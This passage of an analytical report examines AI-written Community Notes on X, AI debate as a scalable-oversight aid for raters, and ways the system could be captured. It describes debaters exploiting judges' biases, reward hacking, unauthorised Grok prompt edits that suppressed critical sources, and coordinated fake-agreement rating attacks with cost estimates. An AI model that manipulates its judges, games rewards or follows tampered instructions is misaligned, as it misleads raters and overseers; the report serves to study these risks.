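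Newer models have not solved the problem. Fan and colleagues asked models to score Weibo notes for relevance, evidence, objectivity, helpfulness and fluency. The average correlation with human scores was 0.21 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V4.1 and 0.25 for Gemini 3.1. DeBERTa, a much smaller and older model trained on the study's own examples, matched the best of them. The large models also scored notes too low, especially on evidence and objectivity, so a filter with that bias would discard well-sourced notes.

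Even a perfect match with the average rater would not be enough for Community Notes, because the bridging algorithm depends on which raters approve of a note. If raters on one side give a note 0.9 and those on the other give it 0.3, a model that predicts 0.6 for everyone gets the average right but misses the disagreement. The reported correlations don't separate raters by viewpoint, so they don't measure how well a model would predict each side's ratings.

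### Correcting the model's bias

A small number of human ratings can correct some of a model's consistent biases. Maia Polo and colleagues assume that a model's judgement reflects human preferences plus distortions from features such as length. In simplified form:

> model's score = β × human score + γ × feature

Their method uses the human ratings to estimate β and γ, then works backwards to the human score:

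> estimated human score = (model's score − γ × feature) ÷ β

For example, when GPT-4.1 compared chatbot answers, γ for length was −0.54, so the model marked longer answers down more than people did. If β is 1 and one answer is one standard deviation longer than the other, the correction adds 0.54 to the longer answer's score. With 20 to 320 human ratings, the corrected judges consistently predicted people's verdicts better than the uncorrected ones. Rescaling the scores alone, without adjusting for features like length, produced most of the improvement.

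The method can go wrong if it leaves out an important feature or if the real relationship is more complicated than the one it fits. A platform would probably also have to fit it separately to raters on each side, since a single correction would again describe an average person. The correction only brings a model closer to the standard it is given, so if it is fitted to raters who like the invented ballot note, the corrected model will rate that note highly too. Maia Polo and colleagues point out that the standard need not be individual people's ratings, so a platform could use experts' accuracy checks instead.

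### Reusing a verdict people have already given

False claims recur, so a platform also needs fewer ratings if it shows an approved note on other posts that make the same claim. Because people have already judged the note, the software only has to determine whether it fits each new post.

X can apply a note about an image or video to other posts that contain the same media. When X introduced the feature for videos, Social Media Today reported that a contributor could mark a note as being about the video rather than the particular post, and the note would then appear automatically on other posts with matching footage. But early in the Israel-Hamas war, ProPublica found debunked images and videos that carried a note on one post but not on another, even after X said it had improved its software.

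Posts with the same footage can also make different claims. A note that correctly dates an old video is useful under a post that presents it as new, but redundant under one that already gives the date. Meta asks contributors to approve the match as well as the note. Li and colleagues similarly suggest letting users vote against a match without voting against the note, and warn that unneeded notes could damage trust.

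Text is harder to match. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, tested whether notes from X could be reused on the rival network Bluesky. They took 340 text claims from X posts written in the last week of May 2026 that later received Helpful notes, and searched for them in 12.8 million Bluesky posts from that week and the next. They found 140 of the claims, in 916 matches. In 48% of the matches, the note was already Helpful when the Bluesky post appeared, so readers could have seen the correction immediately. In about two-thirds of the remaining matches, the note became available within a day.

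The automated system found 70.1% of the known matches, and 72.6% of the matches it proposed were correct. Without human review, it would put more than a quarter of its notes on the wrong posts. Some cases are also hard for people. The two annotators agreed on 92.8% of the pairs they checked, but fewer than 8% of the pairs were matches, so someone who always answered "no" would have been right nearly as often. After correcting for chance, their agreement was 0.573, where 1 is perfect agreement.

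Notes can also go out of date. A note saying police have made no arrests may be accurate on Monday and false by Thursday, and the original raters approved only Monday's version.

Having people confirm each match would remove many of these errors and still save a lot of work. If ten people checked every match that Arora and colleagues' system proposed, each correct match would take about 14 judgements. In Purnell's data, X's raters gave 304 ratings for every AI note that became Helpful. Checking a match is also easier than checking a fact, although on a divisive claim the raters might reopen the original argument.

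### When a prediction becomes a decision

Counting simulated ratings towards a note's status would move the decision furthest from people. Suppose five people rate a note and like it no more than they usually like notes, so their mean residual is zero. A model then adds 40 simulated ratings with a mean residual of 0.55. Under Laprevotte's formula, the note's score is 22 ÷ 53.97, or 0.41, which is enough to pass. The simulated ratings would also bring the note over the ten-rating minimum. It would be safer to use predictions to choose whom to ask, for example by sending a note first to the raters whose votes are hardest to predict.

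When a model that writes notes is trained on raters' approval, people keep the final vote, but their votes become weaker evidence of accuracy. If many of its notes are rated Helpful, the model might have become more accurate, or it might only have learned what raters like. To tell the difference, a platform needs some measure of accuracy that the training didn't use.

A filter saves the most labour for the least loss of control, as long as its mistakes are visible. Raters can reject a bad note that it passes, but nobody finds out when it blocks a good one. The blocked draft never collects ratings, so the mistake can't be used to train the next version of the filter. As with the notes that the Community Writer deletes early, the good notes lost this way may be mainly about divisive subjects.

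X could measure them by submitting a random sample of blocked drafts. In June the Community Writer held back its drafts on about 67,800 posts from the largest feed. A 2% sample would add about 48 notes a day to the roughly 1,400 the writer already submits. Most would probably fail and lower the writer's hit rate, so X would have to leave them out of the quota calculation. Otherwise operators would have a reason not to run the test.

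## Can AI debate help people judge disputed claims?

Models can also help raters without replacing them, by arguing for and against a note before people vote. The idea comes from scalable oversight, which is research on how to help people supervise AI work they could not reliably check on their own.

Rating a well-researched AI note is a small case of this problem. The Community Writer may have searched the web, compared images and discarded several drafts before a rater sees 280 characters and a link. Repeating that research would take far longer than the minute and a half Purnell allowed for a rating. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list limited attention and limited expertise among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI, and raters face both. But an expert with enough time can check a note, so researchers can find out whether a method of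 helping raters worked.

### Two advisers or one

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who may know much less than they do picks the winner. One model wins only if the other loses, so pointing out the other's mistakes helps each model win. The model arguing for the true answer should have an advantage, because a false answer usually needs more false or selective claims, and the opponent may only have to expose one of them.

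If a model had defended the note that misdated the Boston footage, its opponent could have asked which of the three links showed the same footage from 2017. None did, and a rater could have confirmed this quickly without knowing anything about Boston.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong about half the time, and the judge can question the model. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, explains that consultancy's main weakness is that a judge who sees no contrary evidence can't tell whether there is none or the consultant is hiding it. Someone rating a single AI-written note has a similar problem.

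One weakness of debate is that it rewards any argument that wins, including a bad one. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warned that debaters might find a "bug" in the human judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that manipulative style and speaking order can both sway people's verdicts.

### Early results

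In many early debate experiments, judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of argument didn't make judges more accurate. Julian Michael and colleagues tested longer debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues later reported that human judges were up to 88% accurate on a similar task.

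These tests favoured debate because the debaters had read the story and could quote evidence that the judge could not otherwise see. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that when debaters lacked this advantage, AI judges often did no better with a debate than when they answered directly. The researchers read 12 debates about logic problems in which the strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw.

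*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Ethan Elasky and colleagues, suggests that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper tested AI judges on code and logic. Most of their errors came from endorsing wrong answers, which on a notes platform would mean approving inaccurate notes.

Notes fall between these cases. Raters can open the links, so the debaters have no secret evidence, but the debaters will have read much more of the linked material than most raters.

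### Judges with strong beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on a divisive subject, COVID-19. They surveyed 650 Americans and selected 68, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

The judges assessed claims drawn from 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as that homemade masks block germs less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite both accurate sources and misinformation. Each judge rated a claim true or false, followed three rounds of argument, asked questions and then rated it again. Judges couldn't consult the sources themselves.

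| Judges | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The paper's abstract reports improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, which measure how much more accurate their final answers were after debate than after consultancy. In both groups, answers after debate were about seven points more accurate than the judges' first answers. Roughly half of the 15.2-point difference arose because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. The sceptics' 4.7-point difference is not statistically significant.

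Debate seems most useful for protecting judges from a persuasive consultant who is wrong. When a consultant argued against a mainstream judge's correct answer, the judge kept that answer 39.5% of the time. Overall, mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debates.

However, the debates came after the consultancy sessions, and the researchers invited back only 51 of the 68 judges, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of debate's lead could therefore come from the judges' practice and from the selection of more careful judges. The study also had no group that reconsidered without seeing any arguments, so it is unclear how much of the seven-point gain came from the debate itself.

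Debate helped both groups, which matters under a bridging algorithm. If we pick one judge from each side and their errors are independent, the chance that both judge a claim correctly rises from about 40% before the debate to 49% after it. This would help some accurate notes win cross-party approval, but about half of the pairs would still include someone who was wrong.

The researchers also gave GPT-4o personas that matched the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs. These AI judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debates in which the debaters knew the persona, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. But the personas didn't make GPT-4o better at matching the human judges' verdicts. It agreed with them after 66.1% of debates with personas and 67.9% without, so its verdicts would be a poor substitute for the human judges' votes.

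### Claims people know little about

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) aimed to test people on unfamiliar subjects. The questions covered ten developments in science and technology, including synthetic embryo models and mirror-image molecules. One question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had merely funded research and then lost interest. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in six speeches of up to 100 words each.

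The study collected 507 human judgments across five experiments. Only 92 of them come from the main debate experiment.

| What people did | Sample | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then judged a related claim | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then voted in threes | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
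| The same groups, with votes weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

An accuracy of 57.6% is modest for a choice between two statements, since random guessing would average 50%. With 92 people, the difference from 50% could easily be due to chance. The starting figure was low because about half the participants held a mistaken general belief about the topic, and the false statements were written to fit it.

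Changes in individual answers are better evidence that debate helped. Nineteen people switched to the right answer, and only four of the 38 who began with it switched away. If the debate had just confused everyone into guessing, about half of those 38 would have switched. Consultancy, by contrast, raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate.

The benefit of debate may not carry over to related claims, for which the result was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that it does, because people did about as well on a related claim as on the one the models had debated, but the margin of error on that comparison runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better. A platform therefore couldn't assume that a debate about one post would help raters judge a related one.

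AI judges mostly gained less. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models probably knew many of the answers already, so debate could add little. They would not have that prior knowledge when judging a claim about this morning's news.

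### Voting and varied juries

The researchers formed the groups afterwards from people who had separately read the same debate. In weighted voting, each vote counts in proportion to the voter's reported confidence, so one judge who is 90% sure can outvote two who are 40% sure. Weighting changed the result very little, giving 47 correct verdicts out of 72, compared with 45 for a simple majority.

Combining votes also explains only a small part of the rise to 65.3%. Individuals from much the same pool were right about 61% of the time after reading a debate, so most of the improvement came before votes were combined. If their errors had been independent, majorities of three would have been right about 67% of the time, by Condorcet's theorem. The actual figure was 62.5%. This may mean that people who read the same debate tend to be misled by the same bad argument, but with 72 groups the shortfall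 could also be due to chance.

A judge's confidence might be more useful for deciding when to ask for more opinions. Judges who reported at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they gave only 27.6% of the verdicts. Partisans on a platform could claim to be certain, so the weight given to each rater's verdict would have to depend on that rater's record.

Shared errors are more dangerous when debaters can learn to exploit them. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute call systematic human error a weak point for debate. Carro and colleagues report that Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argued in 2026 that juries of varied judges could reduce the problem.

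For example, suppose a misleading chart fools 70% of one kind of rater and 20% of another. A large jury drawn only from the first kind will almost certainly get the claim wrong, and adding more of them makes an error even more likely. If half the jury comes from each kind, the chart fools only 45% of its members on average, and a large jury will usually get the claim right. A mixed jury won't solve the problem if the chart fools most people of both kinds. The bridging algorithm already works somewhat like a mixed jury, but it checks for variety along only one line of disagreement.

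The models on an AI jury may differ less than they appear to. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three models was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single model, because the top models shared most of their mistakes.

Discussion can even favour the wrong side. Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different beliefs and had them deliberate after a debate. They then counted how often judges in the minority changed their answers:

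| AI panel | Correct minority gave way | Incorrect minority gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, judges with the right answer gave it up more often than judges with the wrong answer corrected it. The opposite happened in varied panels, but the effect of variety was statistically significant only with seven judges. Judges in the varied panels differed in both model and persona, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. Requiring three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

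Among people, by contrast, accuracy barely changed when groups of two to four chatted for a few minutes after a debate, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. Neither result gives a platform much reason to add a discussion stage. Community Notes' requirement for agreement also differs from a forced consensus, because its algorithm checks for agreement among separate ratings and nobody has to persuade anyone else.

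### Attaching a debate to a note

A platform could add a debate to the existing rating process in four steps:

1. The software selects a note that has at least ten ratings but still divides raters.
2. One model argues that the note is accurate and that its sources support it, and another argues that it isn't or that they don't. Both must quote the linked pages, and the software checks that the quotations are exact.
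3. A new group of raters reads the arguments, with the speaking order varying at random, and then rates the note.
4. The bridging algorithm scores the new ratings in the usual way.

The models would argue only about accuracy, and raters would still decide whether the post needed a note. In a debate about the Los Angeles ballot rumour, the model defending a correction could quote the Associated Press's explanation of how its website had updated its counts. The opposing model might reply that the Associated Press was defending itself. A debate can show raters what a source says, but raters who distrust the source may still reject the note.

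The note could also bias the raters. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the ideal judge as someone with no prior leaning who doesn't know which answer the untrusted model favours. On a platform, raters who have read an AI writer's note know which side that model took. Showing them the two arguments before the note would reduce this problem, though the arguments would still have to explain what the note claims.

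### What it would cost in raters' time

Six speeches of 100 words take about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Adding Purnell's minute and a half brings each rating to four minutes. The sessions in Rahman and colleagues' study, which included written questions to the debaters, took about 11 minutes each.

In the time that 29 people need to rate a note without a debate, only 11 could rate it with one. With fewer ratings, the note would need a higher mean residual to be published under Laprevotte's formula, 0.73 instead of 0.52. More good notes would therefore stay hidden unless the debate made their ratings much more favourable.

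How much a debate improves accuracy depends on why raters make mistakes. Suppose a debate raises each rater's accuracy from 63% to 70%, as it did for the COVID-19 claims. If raters' errors are independent, a majority of 11 raters with a debate would be right about 92% of the time, and a majority of 29 without one about 93%, so adding 18 raters would help about as much as a debate. But if many raters share a misconception, adding more of them won't correct it, while a debate might. That is a good reason to reserve debates for notes that already have plenty of ratings and are still undecided.

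A shorter exchange might keep most of the benefit. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post about tests with AI judges, reported that the critic's first message accounted for most of the improvement and that removing the rebuttals made almost no difference. One 100-word critique would add about 25 seconds to a rating. But *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that extra rounds helped more when the AI judge was weaker, and hurried volunteers may resemble the weaker judge.

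The forum post also recommends checking whether judges respond to a critique by verifying the claim or simply believe the critique. Even a biased critic can help by pointing judges to the relevant paragraph of a source, as long as they read it.

### From paid participants to volunteers

All the experiments described here used AI judges or recruited participants, and none took place on a live platform. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold in everyday use.

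Attention is probably the largest difference. Carro and colleagues paid participants, tested whether they had read the material, and removed people who rushed. They recruited about 690 people and kept 507, though they dropped some only to balance the groups. A volunteer on X can skip the debate and vote immediately. If mainly patient raters read the arguments, a simple comparison between readers and non-readers would make debate look better than it is.

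Volunteers also choose which notes to rate, often because they care about the outcome. The sceptics in the COVID-19 study held strong views, but they had agreed to spend 11 minutes hearing both sides. Unlike many of the people who would rate a note about missing ballots, they were not trying to help their side win an election.

The experiments also used claims with settled answers. In the first hours after an event, both debaters may lack the decisive evidence. Two models arguing over the Boston footage might have found neither the local television broadcasts nor the original 2017 video. The critic could still have shown that the note's links didn't support it, which would have been enough to reject it. But a debate can't establish what happened if nobody has published the evidence.

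Finally, neither study of people's prior beliefs trained its debaters to win over the judges. If a platform rewarded debaters for winning raters' votes, the training would reinforce misleading arguments that worked. Training with debate can still be better than training a single model on a judge's approval. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that it reduced the tendency to win high scores with wrong answers. That test used AI judges and mathematics problems with known answers, so the researchers could tell when a model was fooling the judge. To detect this on disputed posts, a platform would need experts to check a sample of the verdicts.

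## How could each design be captured?

A party that wants to control corrections can try to influence the requests for notes, the choice of posts, the models that write notes, the people who rate them, or the rules for displaying notes based on those ratings. Most documented attempts have targeted the ratings. But the largest shift in power came from X, which now runs the accounts that write about half of all displayed notes.

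### Requests and candidate posts

X builds its feeds for AI writers from users' requests and other signs of doubt, so a group could skew them by requesting notes only on its opponents' posts. The Small feed takes in only about 428 posts a day, so a campaign that added 43 would enlarge it by a tenth. X weighs requesters' track records, which should weaken indiscriminate campaigns. This won't stop a group that requests notes only on its opponents' false posts, because many of those requests will succeed.

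Requesters can also influence CN Grok's research, because the model receives the sources they suggest most often. According to Miller and colleagues, these are all links to posts on X, so a coordinated group could use them to promote its own version of an event. Nobody appears to have documented a group trying this, and the model can still search elsewhere and raters can still reject the note.

X's own power over the feeds is harder to check. If X left certain posts out of the feeds, AI writers would propose no notes on them, and outsiders would find no rejected draft or hostile vote to investigate. For now, human writers limit the damage because they can write a note on any post they see, but the feeds will matter more if fewer people write.

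### Who runs the AI writers

In May 2026, when eight AI accounts were writing half of all visible notes, Indicator wrote that the power to correct posts was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Five months later, DiResta and colleagues reported that X operated the six accounts that dominated AI note writing.

The two descriptions differ mainly because X had disclosed more by October. Contributors appear under bird-themed aliases, and the public data identified these accounts as AI without naming their operators. Researchers and independent developers run AI writers, and Indicator interviewed three of the researchers in May. Around the beginning of October, Miller and colleagues published their paper on the Community Writer, with code listing the accounts it has used. They put the Community Writer's share of Helpful notes in June at 52%, close to the eight accounts' share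 in May, so X was probably already running most of the eight in May. The published list should let anyone check each account.

For some months, one company wrote about half of the displayed corrections without most readers knowing. X's open data revealed the concentration but not who owned the accounts. Even Purnell attributed the most productive accounts to small outside operators. X now writes more notes than anyone else, although its 2024 guide to the programme stated that the company "doesn't write, rate or moderate notes" unless they break its rules.

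Whether this amounts to capture depends on how effective the raters' veto is. DiResta and colleagues conclude that X has taken back much of the power it gave to users, though they acknowledge that raters still filter the notes. They found that about 9% of the notes from X's accounts, including deleted ones, reached Helpful status. Other leading AI writers did about as well, and some prolific human writers did better. X's large share therefore seems to come more from volume than from unusually good notes. X can afford that volume because it has free access to its own models and posts.

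X would still have to persuade raters on both sides to accept a false note. Raters offer much less protection against a writer that is accurate but selective. Suppose X's accounts write 55 of every 100 Helpful notes, and everyone else's 45 are split evenly between posts from the left and the right. If X's accounts went from an even split to having 70% of their Helpful notes on one side's posts, the overall split would go from 50–50 to 61–39. This could happen even if every note were true and raters judged each one fairly. The shift would be visible in the public data, but X could reply that one side had posted more falsehoods, and the notes alone wouldn't show whether that was true.

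The Community Writer's internal checks may miss such a slant because they rely partly on the same family of Grok models that writes the notes.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

A company can change a chatbot's answers without retraining it by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This happened to Grok at least three times in 2025:

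- In February, users found that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An executive at xAI, Grok's developer, blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and the company removed the instruction.
- On 14 May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt for Grok's replies on X. It promised to publish its prompts, review changes to them and monitor the answers around the clock.
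- In July, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update, live for 16 hours, whose instructions had led Grok to echo extremist posts by users.

xAI said that a single unauthorised edit to the prompt altered public answers across the platform in May. People noticed quickly because the replies were so strange. An instruction to trust one news agency slightly less would be much harder to spot. Publishing the prompt helps only if the published version is the one in use, and it does not show changes made through training.

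Versions of Grok now write most of the AI notes on X, so these incidents matter for the hybrid design too. Raters would probably have rejected a note that brought up South Africa under a post about baseball. The February instruction would have been more dangerous in a note writer, because a model that ignored sources critical of two politicians might have written fewer corrections of their posts, and raters can vote only on notes that have been proposed.

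X has published the prompts for both of the Community Writer's models. But Miller and colleagues explain that CN Grok's prompt is fairly short because specialised training produces most of its behaviour. Outsiders can therefore learn less about CN Grok from its prompt than they could about a general model from detailed instructions.

### Hostile raters in simulation

Truong and colleagues tested how many dishonest raters it takes to break the bridging algorithm. Each of their artificial datasets had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, spread across notes and raters much as they are on X. "Bad" raters voted normally on unhelpful notes but tended to vote down helpful ones. In one version they did this to all helpful notes, without coordinating, and in another only to helpful notes that leaned one way.

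| Bad raters' target | Share of raters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All helpful notes | About 12% | No helpful notes appear, and every published note is unhelpful |
| One side's helpful notes | About 5% | Suppression of that side's notes starts to rise above the other's |
| One side's helpful notes | About 20% | All of that side's helpful notes stay hidden, and the other side's are largely unaffected |

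The simulated notes averaged 92 ratings each, so if 5% to 20% of raters were hostile, a note would receive roughly 5 to 18 hostile ratings.

The algorithm filters out raters who often contradict the final verdicts. This works while bad raters are few, but once they reach about 12% of raters, they change the verdicts, so their votes look accurate and the filter keeps them.

The 12% figure is approximate because it comes from a single simulated dataset for each combination of settings. It also assumes that bad raters misbehave at every opportunity. If they did so only about 70% of the time, more than 20% of raters would have to be bad. The results for targeted suppression are more reliable, since they average 100 datasets. The share of bad raters needed to hide 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and whether they preferred to rate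 their own side's notes.

Other assumptions favour the attackers. The simulated bad raters knew exactly which notes deserved publication, and the simulation included X's core algorithm and rater filter but not its later defences. X has about 1.5 million raters, so 5% would be 75,000 accounts, far more than any known campaign has used.

But the simulation scattered bad raters at random, while a real group can concentrate its votes on a few notes. To hide one note, a group needs only enough of the votes on that note, even if it makes up a small share of all raters. The percentages are therefore more useful for judging the risk that a group silences a whole political side than the risk that it hides a particular correction.

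Silencing a whole side would also be conspicuous to anyone who had the data and could tell which notes belonged to that side. In the simulation, the publication rate for targeted notes fell from about 20% to 1%, while the rate for other notes rose slightly. Truong and colleagues warn, however, that the algorithm's own estimates of slant may be too inaccurate to identify the targeted notes.

### Feigned agreement

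A dishonest group might instead try to get a bad note displayed. This requires support from both sides, but the algorithm infers a rater's side entirely from past ratings. The group's accounts can therefore rate notes as if they disagree with each other, then support the same bad note.

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Stanford University and X, measured this risk offline using X's data from January 2025. It estimated how many extra ratings would lift each recent note over the 0.40 threshold. The table gives the share of notes that needed fewer than ten.

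| Note's score beforehand | Accounts with the range of viewpoints achieved in simulation | Accounts with the full range found among real raters |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's abstract gives 10.7%, but 7.0% is the better estimate because it uses only the viewpoints that the simulated accounts actually acquired. Notes that raters had clearly rejected were not vulnerable. Some of the vulnerable notes may have been good, since the algorithm gives low scores to notes with few ratings. But the estimates come from a simplified search, so the true number of ratings needed may be lower.

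Selvam and colleagues estimate that lifting one such note costs about $30, mostly for phone service, because every rater must verify a phone number. They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score, which makes a coordinated group harder to recognise from its votes.

### X's defences

The figures above describe the core algorithm alone. X has added several safeguards:

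- Software looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar, and can discard those ratings.
- The algorithm recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. If a note then scores too low, it needs more ratings.
- A note needs at least four helpful ratings from each side of the main divide.
- X asks some contributors to rate particular notes. If a note's score among the people X asked differs too much from its overall score, X doesn't display it.

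Selvam and colleagues acknowledge that the four-rating rule adds little protection against faked agreement, since the accounts already seem to come from both sides. The comparison with invited raters is more promising, because a group can't choose who gets invited. If X invited a random 1% of raters, the group would need a hundred times as many accounts, raising the cost to about $3,000 a note. That would deter a prankster but not a government or a well-funded campaign. A group can also spread the cost by using the same accounts on many notes, though this makes their similar votes easier to detect.

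Most of these safeguards can only hold a note back, so they reduce the risk of pollution but do little for a good note that hostile raters are trying to hide. The search for similar accounts could help with both problems, but in an announcement quoted by Social Media Today, X promised only that suspicious ratings would not count towards Helpful status. Selvam and colleagues write that coordinated ratings could also push a displayed note below the threshold. Laprevotte's proposed opposition margin would guarantee a new note's place against only one more hostile rating.

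### What organised groups have done

*Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes*, published by Indicator, describes the best-documented operation, in which five accounts tried to protect the Conservative Party during Britain's 2024 general election by hiding corrective notes. They focused on 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservative accounts. They regularly submitted notes arguing that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words, and rated 97% of the corrective notes on the same posts unhelpful. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election.

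An unusually high proportion of the notes on those posts lost their Helpful status. Indicator did not establish who ran the accounts, and neither the parties nor X had responded by the time it published. The operation sometimes failed, and some of its objections to notes were correct. Notes on politicians' posts during an election also attract honest opposition, so the five accounts may not have caused all the losses.

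Still, five votes can matter, especially against a note that few people have rated. Under Laprevotte's formula, a note with 50 ratings and a mean residual of 0.50 scores 0.42, just enough for display. If five people who would normally give a note 0.4 all rate it unhelpful, the score drops to 0.36 and the note disappears. With 200 initial ratings and the same mean residual, those five votes would lower the score only from 0.48 to 0.46.

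A group also gains from hiding a note temporarily, because most of a post's views come in its first hours, as ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) points out. The rebuttal of the Jacqueline Kennedy rumour had been up for about a day at most when it disappeared, after the Telegram appeal that CJR documented. That appeal went out publicly on a large channel, while the British group was tiny and did not advertise itself. Public appeals are easier to trace, but the people who answer them are separate individuals with ordinary rating histories, so they may be harder for software to classify as a single group.

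Other reports offer weaker evidence. Shortly before the 2024 US election, The Federalist (2024), a conservative outlet, reported that someone on the Harris campaign's Discord server wanted volunteers to block notes they didn't like, which is evidence of one person's intention but not of any effect on notes. *Hijacking Community Notes*, a report by ActiveFence, a company that tracks online threats, examined 2,018 posts promoting content from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian propaganda sites. Only 156 had notes, and the company counted 12% of these, about 19 notes, as supporting the propaganda, but sincere contributors could have written them.

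### Are some of the raters automated?

There is no direct public evidence of automated accounts among the raters. Selvam and colleagues point out that no notes programme offers a public interface for submitting ratings, and X's requirement for a verified phone number makes it more expensive to set up many accounts.

People have automated note writing on X without using its official interface. Web3 Antivirus, a security firm that Indicator identified as X's most active contributor in 2025, did this. Its notes on cryptocurrency scams may well help readers, but the company also has a commercial interest in warning people about them. An account that automates note writing this way might be able to automate ratings too. X publishes each account's ratings, but no one can tell from this data whether a person submitted them.

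Automated raters would be a more serious problem than automated writers. If models both write and rate notes, the argument that people have the final say no longer holds, even if every displayed note passed the usual vote.

### What outsiders can check on X

The strongest protection against interference by X is that outsiders can repeat its calculations. X publishes its scoring code and releases notes, ratings and contributor data daily. If X secretly forced a note onto a post, or removed one that had passed, the published ratings would not produce the status people saw. Grok's users have no comparable way to check an answer.

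The protection has gaps. The data comes out 48 hours late, after most of the audience for a viral post has gone. X develops the code privately and exports it whenever it deploys an update. As of 2024, outsiders could suggest alternative scoring methods but could not yet contribute directly to the core algorithm. X can therefore change the rules on its own, though it can't easily hide the change. It also decides which contributors to notify about a note and gives top writers' notes priority, which lets it influence who votes without altering any vote.

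X's owner, Elon Musk, has an obvious interest in some of the outcomes. He helped spread the false claims about the Los Angeles ballot count, which no note corrected. In February 2025, after notes contradicted President Trump's claim that only 4% of Ukrainians approved of President Zelensky, Musk said that Community Notes was "being gamed" (Indicator, 2025) and promised to fix it. Nobody appears to have shown that X then tilted the scoring towards either side. If X had done so by changing the published algorithm, researchers could have compared the results before and after.

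Outsiders can't check the Community Writer in the same way. Its code and prompts are public, but a researcher without CN Grok can't rerun it to see whether it would write the same notes or skip the same posts. As AI accounts write more of the notes, outsiders can therefore repeat less of the work.

Open data also helps attackers. Selvam and colleagues estimate that learning how the algorithm is likely to score a note takes almost no resources, and that X can't change this without giving up some transparency. But Indicator could find out how the five British accounts had voted only because X publishes ratings. Secrecy would leave such groups less informed but make them much harder for journalists to catch.

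### Less open programmes

Meta and TikTok give no access to their data or algorithms, according to Truong and colleagues. Meta's algorithm is based on X's, so attackers already know its general design, but researchers can't see how Meta has adapted it or who voted for what. If five accounts worked together to hide notes on Facebook, outsiders might notice that some notes had disappeared, but they couldn't find the votes responsible or tell whether the cause was manipulated voting or a decision by Meta.

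Meta has promised the Oversight Board that it will publish data that would close much of this gap. Until then, Meta's programme has one advantage over X's, because Meta has no AI writer of its own supplying half of the notes.

### How many parties must an attacker corrupt?

The designs differ in how many people or companies an attacker has to control, and in what traces an attack would leave.

| Design | Outside group | Company in charge | What outsiders could see |
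|---|---|---|---|
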